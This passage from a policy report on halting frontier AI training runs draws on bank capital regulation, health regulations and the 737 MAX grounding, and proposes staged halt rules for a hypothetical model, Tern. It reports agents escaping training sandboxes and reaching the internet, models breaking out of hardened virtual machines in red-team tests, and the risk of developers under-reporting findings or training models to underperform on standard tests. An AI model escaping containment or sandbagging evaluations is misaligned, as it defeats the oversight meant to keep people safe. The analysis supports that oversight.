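| Bank's estimate of default | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed weight) | 100% | €8.0 million |
| 1.5% | 90% | €7.2 million |
| 0.8% | 75% | €6.0 million |

By lowering its estimate from 1.5% to 0.8%, the bank can either save €1.2 million or keep the €7.2 million and lend €120 million. Nobody can tell from this one loan which estimate was right, since the company will very probably repay in either case.

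Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, describe how German supervisors approved the models. A bank had to have used a model internally for at least three years. Supervisors examined it and then let the bank move the loans it covered to the new system, one portfolio at a time. From then on the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if defaults did not match the estimates. Many banks have more than 100 such models with thousands of parameters, so supervisors approve the method and mostly accept the numbers it produces. (For a bank that operates abroad, home and host supervisors divide the work.)

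### Estimates that cost money, and estimates that don't

The slow approvals in Germany created something close to an experiment. A company might borrow from two large banks at once, and both would estimate its chance of default within a year. At one bank, the loan had already moved to the new system, so a higher estimate required the bank to hold more capital. At the other, the loan was still waiting for approval, and the estimate had no effect on capital.

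Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 used risk models, and those 45 made about half of the loans. For the same company in the same year, risk estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected a bank's capital requirement, which cut that requirement by 12.5–17.5%. Yet the loans with the lower estimates defaulted slightly more often. Their interest rates were also higher, averaging 8.8% compared with 7.9%, so the banks seem to have known that these loans were risky.

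The errors were largest for the loans that banks rated safest, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital.

| Estimated chance of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.7 | €9.4 |
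| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.5 | €14.3 |

If capital requirements had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold. The 2009 recession doesn't explain this gap, because it persisted through the recovery, and the same banks' estimates for loans awaiting approval were about right or slightly too high.

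Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. The problem was mainly in new loans. Estimates for existing loans did not suddenly fall when the loans moved to the new system, a drop that supervisors would have noticed. One likely cause is that banks gave less weight to unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at telling good borrowers from bad, so supervisors had picked the right models, but the banks' incentives changed once capital depended on the results.

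Plosser and Santos found a similar pattern in the United States. They compared 15 banks' risk estimates for 14,870 syndicated loans, which several lenders share, between 2010 and 2013. The most optimistic bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and the most pessimistic bank's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low figure, tended to report lower risk. Across whole portfolios, the difference between weak and strong banks reached one percentage point, enough to change a typical portfolio's risk-weighted assets by about a third.

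This study compares banks' estimates with each other, not with actual defaults, so it can't show which bank was right. Weak banks might simply be more relaxed about risk, but the pattern also held within individual banks as their capital rose and fell, and weak banks' estimates explained the interest rates they charged less well. The link with capital was weaker for publicly traded companies, which outsiders know more about. The German gap was also smaller for the few companies that had an outside credit rating, possibly because supervisors could compare the estimate with the rating.

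### Common borrowers and on-site inspections

Supervisors can make that comparison themselves by giving many banks the same borrowers to assess. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 large international banks estimated the risk of lending to a common set of governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed on how risky they were by enough to move an outlier bank's capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%. Most banks differed by less.

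The banks agreed most about companies and least about governments. The Committee thought a shortage of data might be part of the reason, since the borrowers on the list rarely default. In 2016 it repeated the exercise for household and small-business loans at 35 banks. The European Banking Authority runs its own comparisons, and its *Chart Pack from the 2019 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* shows banks' estimates alongside the defaults that followed.

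A common portfolio shows which banks are outliers, but someone has to inspect the models to find out why. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, did this in a targeted review that included 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and produced more than 5,000 findings for the banks to fix (ECB, 2021). The ECB estimated that about a third of the findings had a material impact on capital requirements or on how the bank managed its risks.

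The review added €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets over three years. At a capital requirement of 8%, the banks needed at least €22 billion more capital. GlobalCapital's *ECB* reports that risk-weighted assets rose 12% and the main capital ratio fell 0.71 percentage points. If a bank's ratio started at 15%, a fall of that size would mean its risk-weighted assets rose only about 5%, so the 12% presumably refers to the assets under the models the ECB reviewed.

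Supervisors had already approved all these models, yet the review still found thousands of problems. Most of the corrections were upward, though not every problem was a case of under-reporting, and the review was also meant to make banks' methods consistent.

### A floor under the banks' own figures

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a blunter remedy, the output floor. A bank that uses its own models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the standard weights that regulators set. The total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard total.

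Suppose a bank's standard total is €100 billion and its models give €60 billion. It would need €4.8 billion of capital without the floor. The floor makes it use €72.5 billion instead, which raises the requirement to €5.8 billion. The models can therefore lower its requirement by at most 27.5%.

The floor stops extreme under-reporting but not moderate under-reporting. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49.0% for loans under approved models and 61.6% for loans still under the standard approach. The average under approved models was therefore about 80% of the standard one, above the 72.5% floor, even though the estimates behind it were much too low. The comparison is rough because the floor applies to a bank's total and the Committee has since changed the standard weights.

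Countries have been slow to adopt the floor. The EU set it at 50% in January 2025, raised it to 55% in 2026 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary exceptions that last longer. The UK is due to start in January 2027.

The United States is taking a different approach. Its largest banks have had to calculate their requirements twice, with standard weights and with their own models, and meet the stricter result, which is in effect a floor of 100%. In March 2026 three federal agencies proposed a single calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). Banks would no longer use their own models for credit risk, but they could still use them for market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital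 Framework* notes that the proposal rejects the output floor for market risk, and warns that other countries might respond by relaxing their own rules.

The proposal replaced a controversial one from 2023 (R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* gives the history). The comment period closed on 18 June 2026, but the agencies had not set a date for banks to comply. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that without a compliance date, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the resources to start work.

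### When the Basel Committee found the EU non-compliant

The Basel Committee cannot make any of these governments hurry, because its standards have no legal force until countries write them into their own rules. It doesn't approve any bank's model either. But it can send a team of reviewers from other countries to compare a member's rules with the standard, and publish a grade.

In December 2014 the Basel Committee published its assessment of the EU, covering the nine member states that belonged to the Committee. It graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, the second lowest of four grades. A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee Assesses the EU Implementation of the Basel Capital Framework* lists the grades for the 14 parts of the rules. Eight were compliant, four were largely compliant, and the rules on banks' own credit models were materially non-compliant. The rules on counterparty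 risk, the risk that the other side of a derivatives contract fails to pay, got the lowest grade. This was mainly because the EU had exempted certain derivatives from a capital charge, according to the Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D300*.

The European Commission replied the same day in its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014). It called the review programme a welcome contribution and pointed out that the EU applied rules designed for large international banks to all 8,000 of its banks. The rating agency Fitch thought that compliance would help restore investors' confidence in banks' figures, but that fixing all the major problems would require a change in EU law (The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*). Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* argued that the ECB could deal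 with some of these problems sooner.

The EU eventually rewrote its law. The new version, which applied from January 2025, introduced the output floor but kept an exemption for derivatives with ordinary companies. The Committee could not impose a penalty during the intervening ten years.

The reviews also reveal little about how strictly a supervisor treats its own banks. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) acknowledged that country assessments looked almost entirely at domestic rules, and left supervision in practice to separate studies such as the common-portfolio study. Those studies may be more useful than the reviews, because no national supervisor could have collected estimates from so many foreign banks. Supervisors then used the results to press the outliers among their own banks.

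An AI body with the Basel Committee's powers could report that Tern's home state had lax testing rules and show that the home institute gave the same models lower scores than other institutes did. It could not rule that Tern had crossed the threshold. Final authority would stay with the home state, much as in Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries, but without the trade penalties they propose. Banking is therefore good evidence of how the two lower layers behave, but it gives little reason to think rivals would obey an international ruling.

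### What a halt agreement could take from banking

The German result supports the worry that developers such as OpenAI would be less candid if a finding could halt a run. The banks' estimates were about right while nothing depended on them. Without anyone deciding to lie, a developer's staff might stop looking for better prompts once the model had failed a test, just as a loan officer might leave out a doubt about a borrower.

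The institute would therefore have to repeat some of the tests after the results had started to matter, as well as approving the developer's test procedure before training begins. It could also compare the developer's official result with its other behaviour, as economists did when they found that German banks charged high interest on loans they reported as safe. If Tern's developer signs "not crossed" while telling pharmaceutical companies that Tern can do the work of a senior virologist, the institute has good reason to test again.

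Banks and developers have slightly different incentives to under-report. A bank saves a little capital each time it lowers a risk estimate, whereas a developer benefits only if understating its estimate for a model brings it from just above the threshold to below it and so avoids a halt. Under-reporting should therefore cluster around borderline cases, and institutes could concentrate their retests there. Developers short of money also deserve extra attention if they behave like banks short of capital.

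Common test sets would also work well for AI. The 32 banks agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but not on how risky they were, and AI institutes might likewise agree that Tern is more dangerous than its predecessor but not that it has crossed the threshold. Because a halt trigger depends on the level of risk, developers could assess the same test cases as accredited institutes, so that the international body would know which of them consistently gave low risk scores. The body should collect all the answers before any participant sees another's. Plosser and Santos warn that when regulators compare banks with each other, a bank may report what it expects the others to report rather than what it believes.

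The agreement should also leave developers fewer choices. In the German data, capital requirements matched actual losses less closely when banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves. For Tern, the equivalent inputs are the time limit, the tools and the number of attempts.

The output floor is harder to copy, because a developer's finding is not a number to which a 72.5% floor can apply. But an agreement could limit how far a developer may depart from a simple standard test. Suppose the national institute runs a fixed set of automated biology tests on every checkpoint. If Tern scores above a set mark, its developer may present evidence that the model is less dangerous than the score suggests. That evidence could lower the finding from "crossed" to "cannot rule it out", which still requires a referral. Only the institute or the international body could lower it to "not crossed".

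Such a floor would cause false alarms about models that do well only on written questions. Banks make a similar complaint about standard risk weights, which treat safe and risky companies too much alike. These false alarms seem acceptable because each would lead to a referral, not a halt. The bigger danger is that a developer would train its model to do badly on the standard tests. The institute would need to keep the questions secret and change them often.

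### Banks have defaults to count

Anyone could see that the German banks' estimates were wrong by counting the borrowers who defaulted. The 2008 data included 51,332 loans under approved models, and between 2% and 3% of such loans defaulted each year, or more than a thousand. For the safest group, the banks estimated a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. Among 10,000 loans, that means 53 defaults instead of six, a difference a supervisor would notice within a year.

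No AI model has caused the kind of catastrophe that a halt trigger is meant to prevent. Suppose developers put the chance that each new frontier model will cause one at 0.06%, and the true figure is 0.53%. If they trained ten such models a year, the first catastrophe would come after about 19 years on average. Until then, the record would contain no catastrophes, whichever figure was right. Even banks, with all their data, disagreed most about the risk of lending to governments, which seldom default.

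A trigger finding, though, is about what a model can do, and testers with better methods may later show that a model could do something its developer had ruled out. An agreement could therefore require developers to keep every checkpoint they had found "not crossed", and institutes to retest a random sample of them a year later. The share of findings that the retests overturned would be the closest equivalent to a default rate. With perhaps a few dozen checkpoints a year, it would take several years to tell whether a developer with many overturned findings had been careless or just unlucky.

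Banking supervision also relies on having time to correct mistakes. German banks had up to five years to move their loans to the new system, partly because supervisors could not examine all the models at once, and the ECB's review took several more years. A bank with too little capital is safe as long as it raises more before the next crisis. If Tern's developer wrongly signs "not crossed", a correction three years later would come long after the company had finished training the model and perhaps its successors.

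## Stopping a training run before the international body rules

Bank supervisors could take years to correct a mistake, but Tern's borderline run ends on day 90, so somebody may have to stop it before the international body has ruled. The developer can do this fastest because it controls the training job and needs nobody's permission. It also loses little work, since staff can save a checkpoint and resume from it later.

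### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026, prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, while it isolated its research machines better and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and first trained at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved. The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

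This is the closest any developer has come to halting over a capability threshold, because OpenAI acted partly on a conclusion of "cannot rule it out". But OpenAI also decided which work to stop and when it was safe to restart, and its rivals did not have to follow. Anthropic said at the time that it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

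One of the August changes would suit a halt agreement because it favours stopping when there is doubt. A serious alert now pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

A month later the company had trouble stopping a run in time. On 20 September an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this run, staff stopped it roughly two hours late.

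OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, closed the gap, and gave up training the model involved. It disclosed the incident on 25 September and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Only OpenAI could decide when it was confident. A foreign government would have heard about the incident five days late and had to take the company's word that training had stopped.

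OpenAI has since tested the new barriers by having its own models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October. OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops the output if the system itself fails. Researchers do not each have to write a stop into their own programs, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains. The delay comes from cached permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

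The 35-second figure may not apply to every kind of training, because Control Room covers jobs in which a model produces output. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce answers before it can learn from them, so cutting off its output stalls the run. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model mostly learns to predict existing text, so an inspector should ask how fast OpenAI can stop a pretraining run.

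Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No incident prompted the decision, and Amodei, the company's CEO, said he would postpone the run again if necessary. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the run is now due to start in January instead of November and that the company has moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety work.

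Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay applies only to pretraining, and Anthropic's other research continues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Lifland estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects his model slightly understates the effect.

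Anthropic's other measure, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland predicts that this wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A halt agreement should therefore restrict how a company uses a checkpoint as well as the training itself. Otherwise Tern's developer could stop the run and use the checkpoint to design Tern's successor.

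### Could a government order a stop today?

Laws that block a release usually apply when a company sells or publishes something. An order to stop training would interfere with what a company does on computers it owns or rents, before any customer has the product. Governments have far fewer laws that allow this. The EU, for example, probably cannot order a company to stop a training run.

**United States.** No federal statute clearly lets the government stop a training run because of what the model can do. The June export-control letter restricted access to finished models, and the FRONTIER Act, which would cover training, is still a bill.

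A president who wanted to stop the run quickly would probably use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. Government lawyers could argue that a data centre is a facility, so the president can direct its chips away from Tern. But Congress wrote the Act to get goods made, and most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. No court has ruled on whether those powers can be used to stop AI research. The president could also try emergency economic powers, but these require a threat that comes largely from abroad and a foreign interest in the property concerned, which might be missing if an American company is training in Ohio.

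The Supreme Court has limited what a president can do without Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the court ruled against him within two months because no statute allowed the seizure. An order to stop Tern could go out in a day, but a judge could suspend it almost as quickly.

Two other bills would create shutdown powers, according to Stan. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave control of the switch to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Experts doubt that a switch would work on a model running in data centres around the world, some of them outside the company's control. A training run is easier to stop because it is one job on machines that the developer can identify.

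California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can sue for fines, but the law doesn't let the state block a release or stop a training run. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down training.

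Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models, but the order gives them no new authority over companies. In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards, according to a related item in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A judge could perhaps forbid certain training until the safeguards were in place, though the ban would be based on the company's conduct and not on a capability threshold.

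New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying, though not from training, a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version is much closer to California's law. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general enforces it with fines.

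**United Kingdom.** Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could be the home state of a frontier model. The AI minister left room for legislation in July, but the business secretary rejected mandatory testing in December 2026. The AI Security Institute therefore cannot demand a checkpoint or stop a run.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers one strong emergency power, to make regulations that prohibit specified activities. They can use it if an emergency has happened or is about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing law might be too slow. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can take effect the same day. They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

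A minister could probably use this Act if a model were escaping from a data centre, but would find it much harder to present a model's good score on a biology test as an emergency "about to occur". Ministers did not use the Act's emergency powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 also covers AI, but only when someone acquires control of a company or asset, which a company does not do by training its own model.

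China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, expressly exclude developers who research and use the technology without offering it to the public. Officials can therefore use them to suspend a public chatbot but not the training of an unreleased model. The Emergency Response Law lets local governments suspend business activities that could make an emergency worse, but it was written for events such as natural disasters, accidents and epidemics.

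The National Security Law is broader and provides for security reviews of key technologies and "other major matters and activities". Chinese officials can also act quickly under general powers. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later, the internet regulator opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. A Chinese AI developer that received a similar instruction would presumably stop before contesting it. Foreign governments would find it harder to confirm that the instruction had been given, or to predict when it would be.

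| Place | Closest legal power | Who acts | How fast | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Defense Production Act | President | A day, then the courts | Untested |
| California | SB 53 | Attorney general | As fast as a lawsuit | No |
| New York | RAISE Act, from 2027 | Attorney general | As fast as a lawsuit | No |
| UK | Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Same day | Only in an emergency |
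| China | National Security Law | Central government | Days, judging by Didi | Probably |

A government that signed a halt agreement today might lack the legal power to carry out the international body's ruling. Each signatory would first need a statute that explicitly covers AI training and allows a temporary stop before the body rules.

### Amodei's proposed statute

Amodei has outlined five principles for a possible American law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the company's practices. The government could block releases, internal use and frontier training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A waiting period would limit how fast models could help build their successors, and the fifth principle is to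 pace the development of frontier AI.

Amodei wants the blocking power to be used through a "well-defined administrative process", to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has an interest in that condition after the export-control letter in June, but any developer that had to stop a run would too. States could set stricter rules than the federal law, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

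The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. During it, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Sixty days would be enough for a 30-day government test and a 30-day ruling, so the wait would fit well with a layered system. It would not stop Tern, though, because it restricts what the developer does with a new model, not how long the developer trains it.

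Some critics find these principles too weak. Lifland supports the blocking power but would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research than block models that reach a threshold without better safety. A cap would avoid the need to determine whether a trigger has been reached, but it would slow down harmless research, and somebody would have to decide what counts as AI research.

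Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability. He objects to the underlying assumption that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already argued in September that the head of the company winning the race should not set its pace. Karpf's point is a good argument against relying on voluntary pauses, and it also supports giving a government the power to stop a run.

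Critics on the right suspect the motives behind the plan. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from Amodei's proposed rules. Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's delay shows that they don't need it. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and Anthropic carried on when OpenAI paused in August. The worry about self-interest is more serious, because a large company can absorb the cost of tests and idle chips more easily than a small one. A high compute filter would exempt most small developers.

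Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which could revive largely stalled legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

### What the health regulations let states do first

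The International Health Regulations, which bind more than 190 countries, already combine early national action with a later international decision. A government that learns of an urgent outbreak has 48 hours to assess it using four questions: whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours.

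The WHO can also act on reports from other sources. When it asks the country concerned to verify a report, that country has 24 hours to give a first reply. The Director-General then hears from the country and a committee of experts before deciding whether there is an international emergency, and the country cannot veto the decision. If the Director-General declares one, the WHO issues temporary recommendations, which states don't have to follow and which lapse after three months unless the WHO renews them.

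Under Article 43, states may also take stricter measures than the WHO recommends. These must be based on scientific evidence and may not restrict travel and trade more than reasonable alternatives would. If a measure significantly disrupts traffic, for example by turning travellers away or holding goods for more than 24 hours, the state must tell the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. The WHO can ask the state to reconsider, and the state must review the measure within three months.

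The West African Ebola epidemic shows why states might not want to wait for an international ruling. Guinea's outbreak became public in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August. If the international body took as long to decide on Tern, it would rule weeks after the run had finished.

Acting first has problems too. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Within two days Britain had stopped flights from the region, and other countries followed. South Africa complained that these countries were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing. A developer that reports a worrying result might also feel punished if its run stops while a less careful competitor's continues. During the pandemic many governments also restricted travel against the WHO's advice, and the WHO could do little more than ask them to explain.

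A halt agreement could copy the health regulations' 24-hour notice, 48-hour deadline for giving reasons and low standard for reporting. It would need a stronger final step, because the regulations give nobody the power to make a state lift a measure that turns out to be unjustified. Even this undemanding system lost an important member when the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

### How regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

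No international body can ground an aircraft model. National regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX one after another in March 2019. A MAX flown by Lion Air had crashed in Indonesia the previous October, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off on 10 March, killing 157.

| Date in March 2019 | Regulators that grounded or banned the MAX | Position of the US regulator |
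|---|---|---|
| 11 | China, then Indonesia | The aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, the UK, then the EU's agency and India | It sees no basis for a grounding |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States | It grounds the aircraft |

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within a day of the second crash. Its regulator pointed out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted data showing a common cause. It grounded the MAX about three and a half days after the crash, when satellite tracking and evidence from the site suggested that the two crashes were linked. Investigators later connected both to software that pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

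The regulator in Boeing's home country was therefore among the last to act, although it knew the aircraft best. It had also delegated much of the original safety certification to Boeing's own employees. This fits the worry that an AI developer's home state would be lenient. But the MAX is only one case, and the early alarm was right, so it does not show how often such alarms would be wrong.

Countries also lifted their groundings at very different times. The FAA cleared the redesigned MAX in November 2020, and the EU's agency did so in January 2021. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023. An AI developer would find it very hard to plan around a halt that one country lifted two years after another, which is a good reason to let a single body end it.

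Regulators could ground the MAX independently because each controlled its own airspace. China did not need American consent to keep the aircraft out. No country can stop a training run in a data centre abroad this way. A foreign institute's alarm would stop Tern only if the agreement required the home state, or the state where the chips are located, to act on it.

### A provisional halt for Tern

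An agreement could let four parties stop a training run before the international body rules. The developer could stop it at any time. The home state's institute and the authority responsible for the data centre could each order a stop. An accredited foreign institute could issue a stop notice that the home state must carry out within 24 hours, even if it disagrees. The foreign institute's power is the most intrusive, so it should require the most evidence.

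Whoever starts the halt should notify the international body within 24 hours and give written reasons within 48. The notice should identify the checkpoint by its hash, name the threshold and attach at least one test result from an accredited evaluator, with the settings needed to repeat it. If the test concerns biological weapons, the public version of the notice can describe the kind of task and leave out the answers.

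The evidence could then become more demanding as the halt gets longer:

| Stage | Length | What is needed |
|---|---|---|
| First stop | 15 days | One accredited institute's result on the registered checkpoint |
| Extension | Up to 30 more days | A joint retest that reproduces the result |
| Final halt | Until the body lifts it | The panel's finding that Tern has crossed the threshold |

If the retest fails to reproduce the result, the halt ends on the fifteenth day. The same institute should not be able to use the same test to stop the next checkpoint unless the score has clearly risen. Otherwise it could interrupt a run every ten days. A developer should be able to ask a duty member of the panel to cancel an obviously defective notice, such as one that identifies the wrong checkpoint, within 72 hours.

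It is harder to decide what should happen if the panel rules late. If the halt lapses automatically, as a provisional order would under the FRONTIER Act, a state that wants training to continue has a reason to delay the panel. Two institutes will also have obtained the worrying result by the extension stage, so the halt should probably stay in place. The body could pay the developer for each day the panel is late, which would give the body a reason to hurry.

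During a halt, the developer could not update the weights, start another run from the checkpoint or use the checkpoint in research. Institutes would still need to test the checkpoint and may have to train a copy a little further to bring out its abilities, so the agreement should exempt supervised testing. The developer could use its idle chips for other permitted work, which would reduce its losses.

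Compensation should cover the rent on chips that the developer could not use elsewhere, but not lost profits, which nobody could estimate reliably. If an alarm raised in good faith proves wrong, a common fund financed by developers could cover the rent. The institute's government should pay only if the institute ignored the rules on evidence. The common fund should also compensate a developer that stopped voluntarily and reported the result, so that it loses less by reporting openly than South Africa did.

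Companies may accept some version of this. In a recent policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to determining "when and how development should slow or stop", but it did not say that anyone else should be able to stop its training runs.

### Days of training under each rule

In the borderline case, the company saves the checkpoint on day 0 and signs a finding of "not crossed, with some uncertainty" on day 10. On day 30 the home institute also finds "not crossed", but the rival's institute finds "crossed". A joint retest takes 15 days, and the panel then needs a month.

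| Event | Calendar day | Days trained since the checkpoint, waiting for the ruling | Days trained since the checkpoint, halting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company signs its finding | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The rival's institute gives notice | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The joint retest ends | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| The panel rules | 75 | 75 | 30 |

If the panel's finding is "crossed", the halt-first rule will have prevented 45 days of training. With 20,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, that is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under the waiting rule, the developer would also have to lock away several later checkpoints, all probably more capable than the one the panel judged. If the ruling took another 15 days, the run would finish first.

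If the panel finds "not crossed", the company finishes 45 days late, on day 135 instead of day 90. That is slightly longer than the six-week delay Anthropic chose for its next model. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the idle time costs $1.2 million a day, or $54 million in total. If the retest does not confirm the alarm, the delay is only 15 days and costs $18 million.

Whether to halt before the body rules depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. With the error rates used earlier, there was about a 7% chance that Tern had crossed when only one of three institutes found "crossed". A 45-day halt on that evidence would waste about $50 million on average. It would be worth it if training a model that had crossed for another 45 days would cause more than about $720 million in expected harm. Training that raised the chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by about one in 1,400 would cause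 that much.

The staged halt lowers the break-even harm further. A retest that exposed every false alarm and confirmed every real crossing would bring it down to about $240 million. No retest is that accurate, but the drop shows how much of the cost of halting first comes from the month spent waiting for the panel.

A developer that fell six weeks behind could lose customers and staff that no fund would replace, and this would probably be a greater loss than rent. Its government might also lose part of a national lead. These losses would be smaller if competitors' runs had to stop at the same threshold. They are a strong reason to test all large runs on the same schedule, since otherwise the first developer tested could also be the first to fall behind.

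The agreement could reduce the danger further by pausing training when the company itself is unsure. If Tern's words "with some uncertainty" triggered a 15-day stop on day 10, the home institute could test a model that was no longer changing. The institute would have to cut its 20-day test to 15 days, or Tern would resume training before the result arrived. Embedded evaluators should also be able to report the doubt themselves, in case the developer leaves those words out to avoid the stop.

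## Training runs on computers in another country

An order to halt Tern works only if someone with access to the chips carries it out, and the chips may be outside the developer's country. Suppose the developer is British and rents its 20,000 chips in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The chips are American designs, so the seller needed a US licence to export them. Britain is the home state, the UAE is the host state, and the United States is the supplier.

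| State | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (home) | The company's staff, records and test results, if the company or the law allows | The company, through its managers and its money |
| UAE (host) | The chips, their electricity use and the customer's name | The machines, by cutting the power or seizing them |
| United States (supplier) | How many chips it licensed, and whatever the buyer has to report | Future deliveries |

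Emirati inspectors could count the chips but would not know what Tern can do. British testers might know what it can do, but they could not confirm from London that the chips had stopped.

If the UAE cut the power, the company might still be able to resume training in another country from a copy of a saved checkpoint. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint with everything needed to resume training takes up roughly 15 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second could copy abroad in about 20 minutes. The UAE can therefore end the run on its own soil, but Britain is best placed to stop the company from restarting it elsewhere.

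### The Gulf data centres

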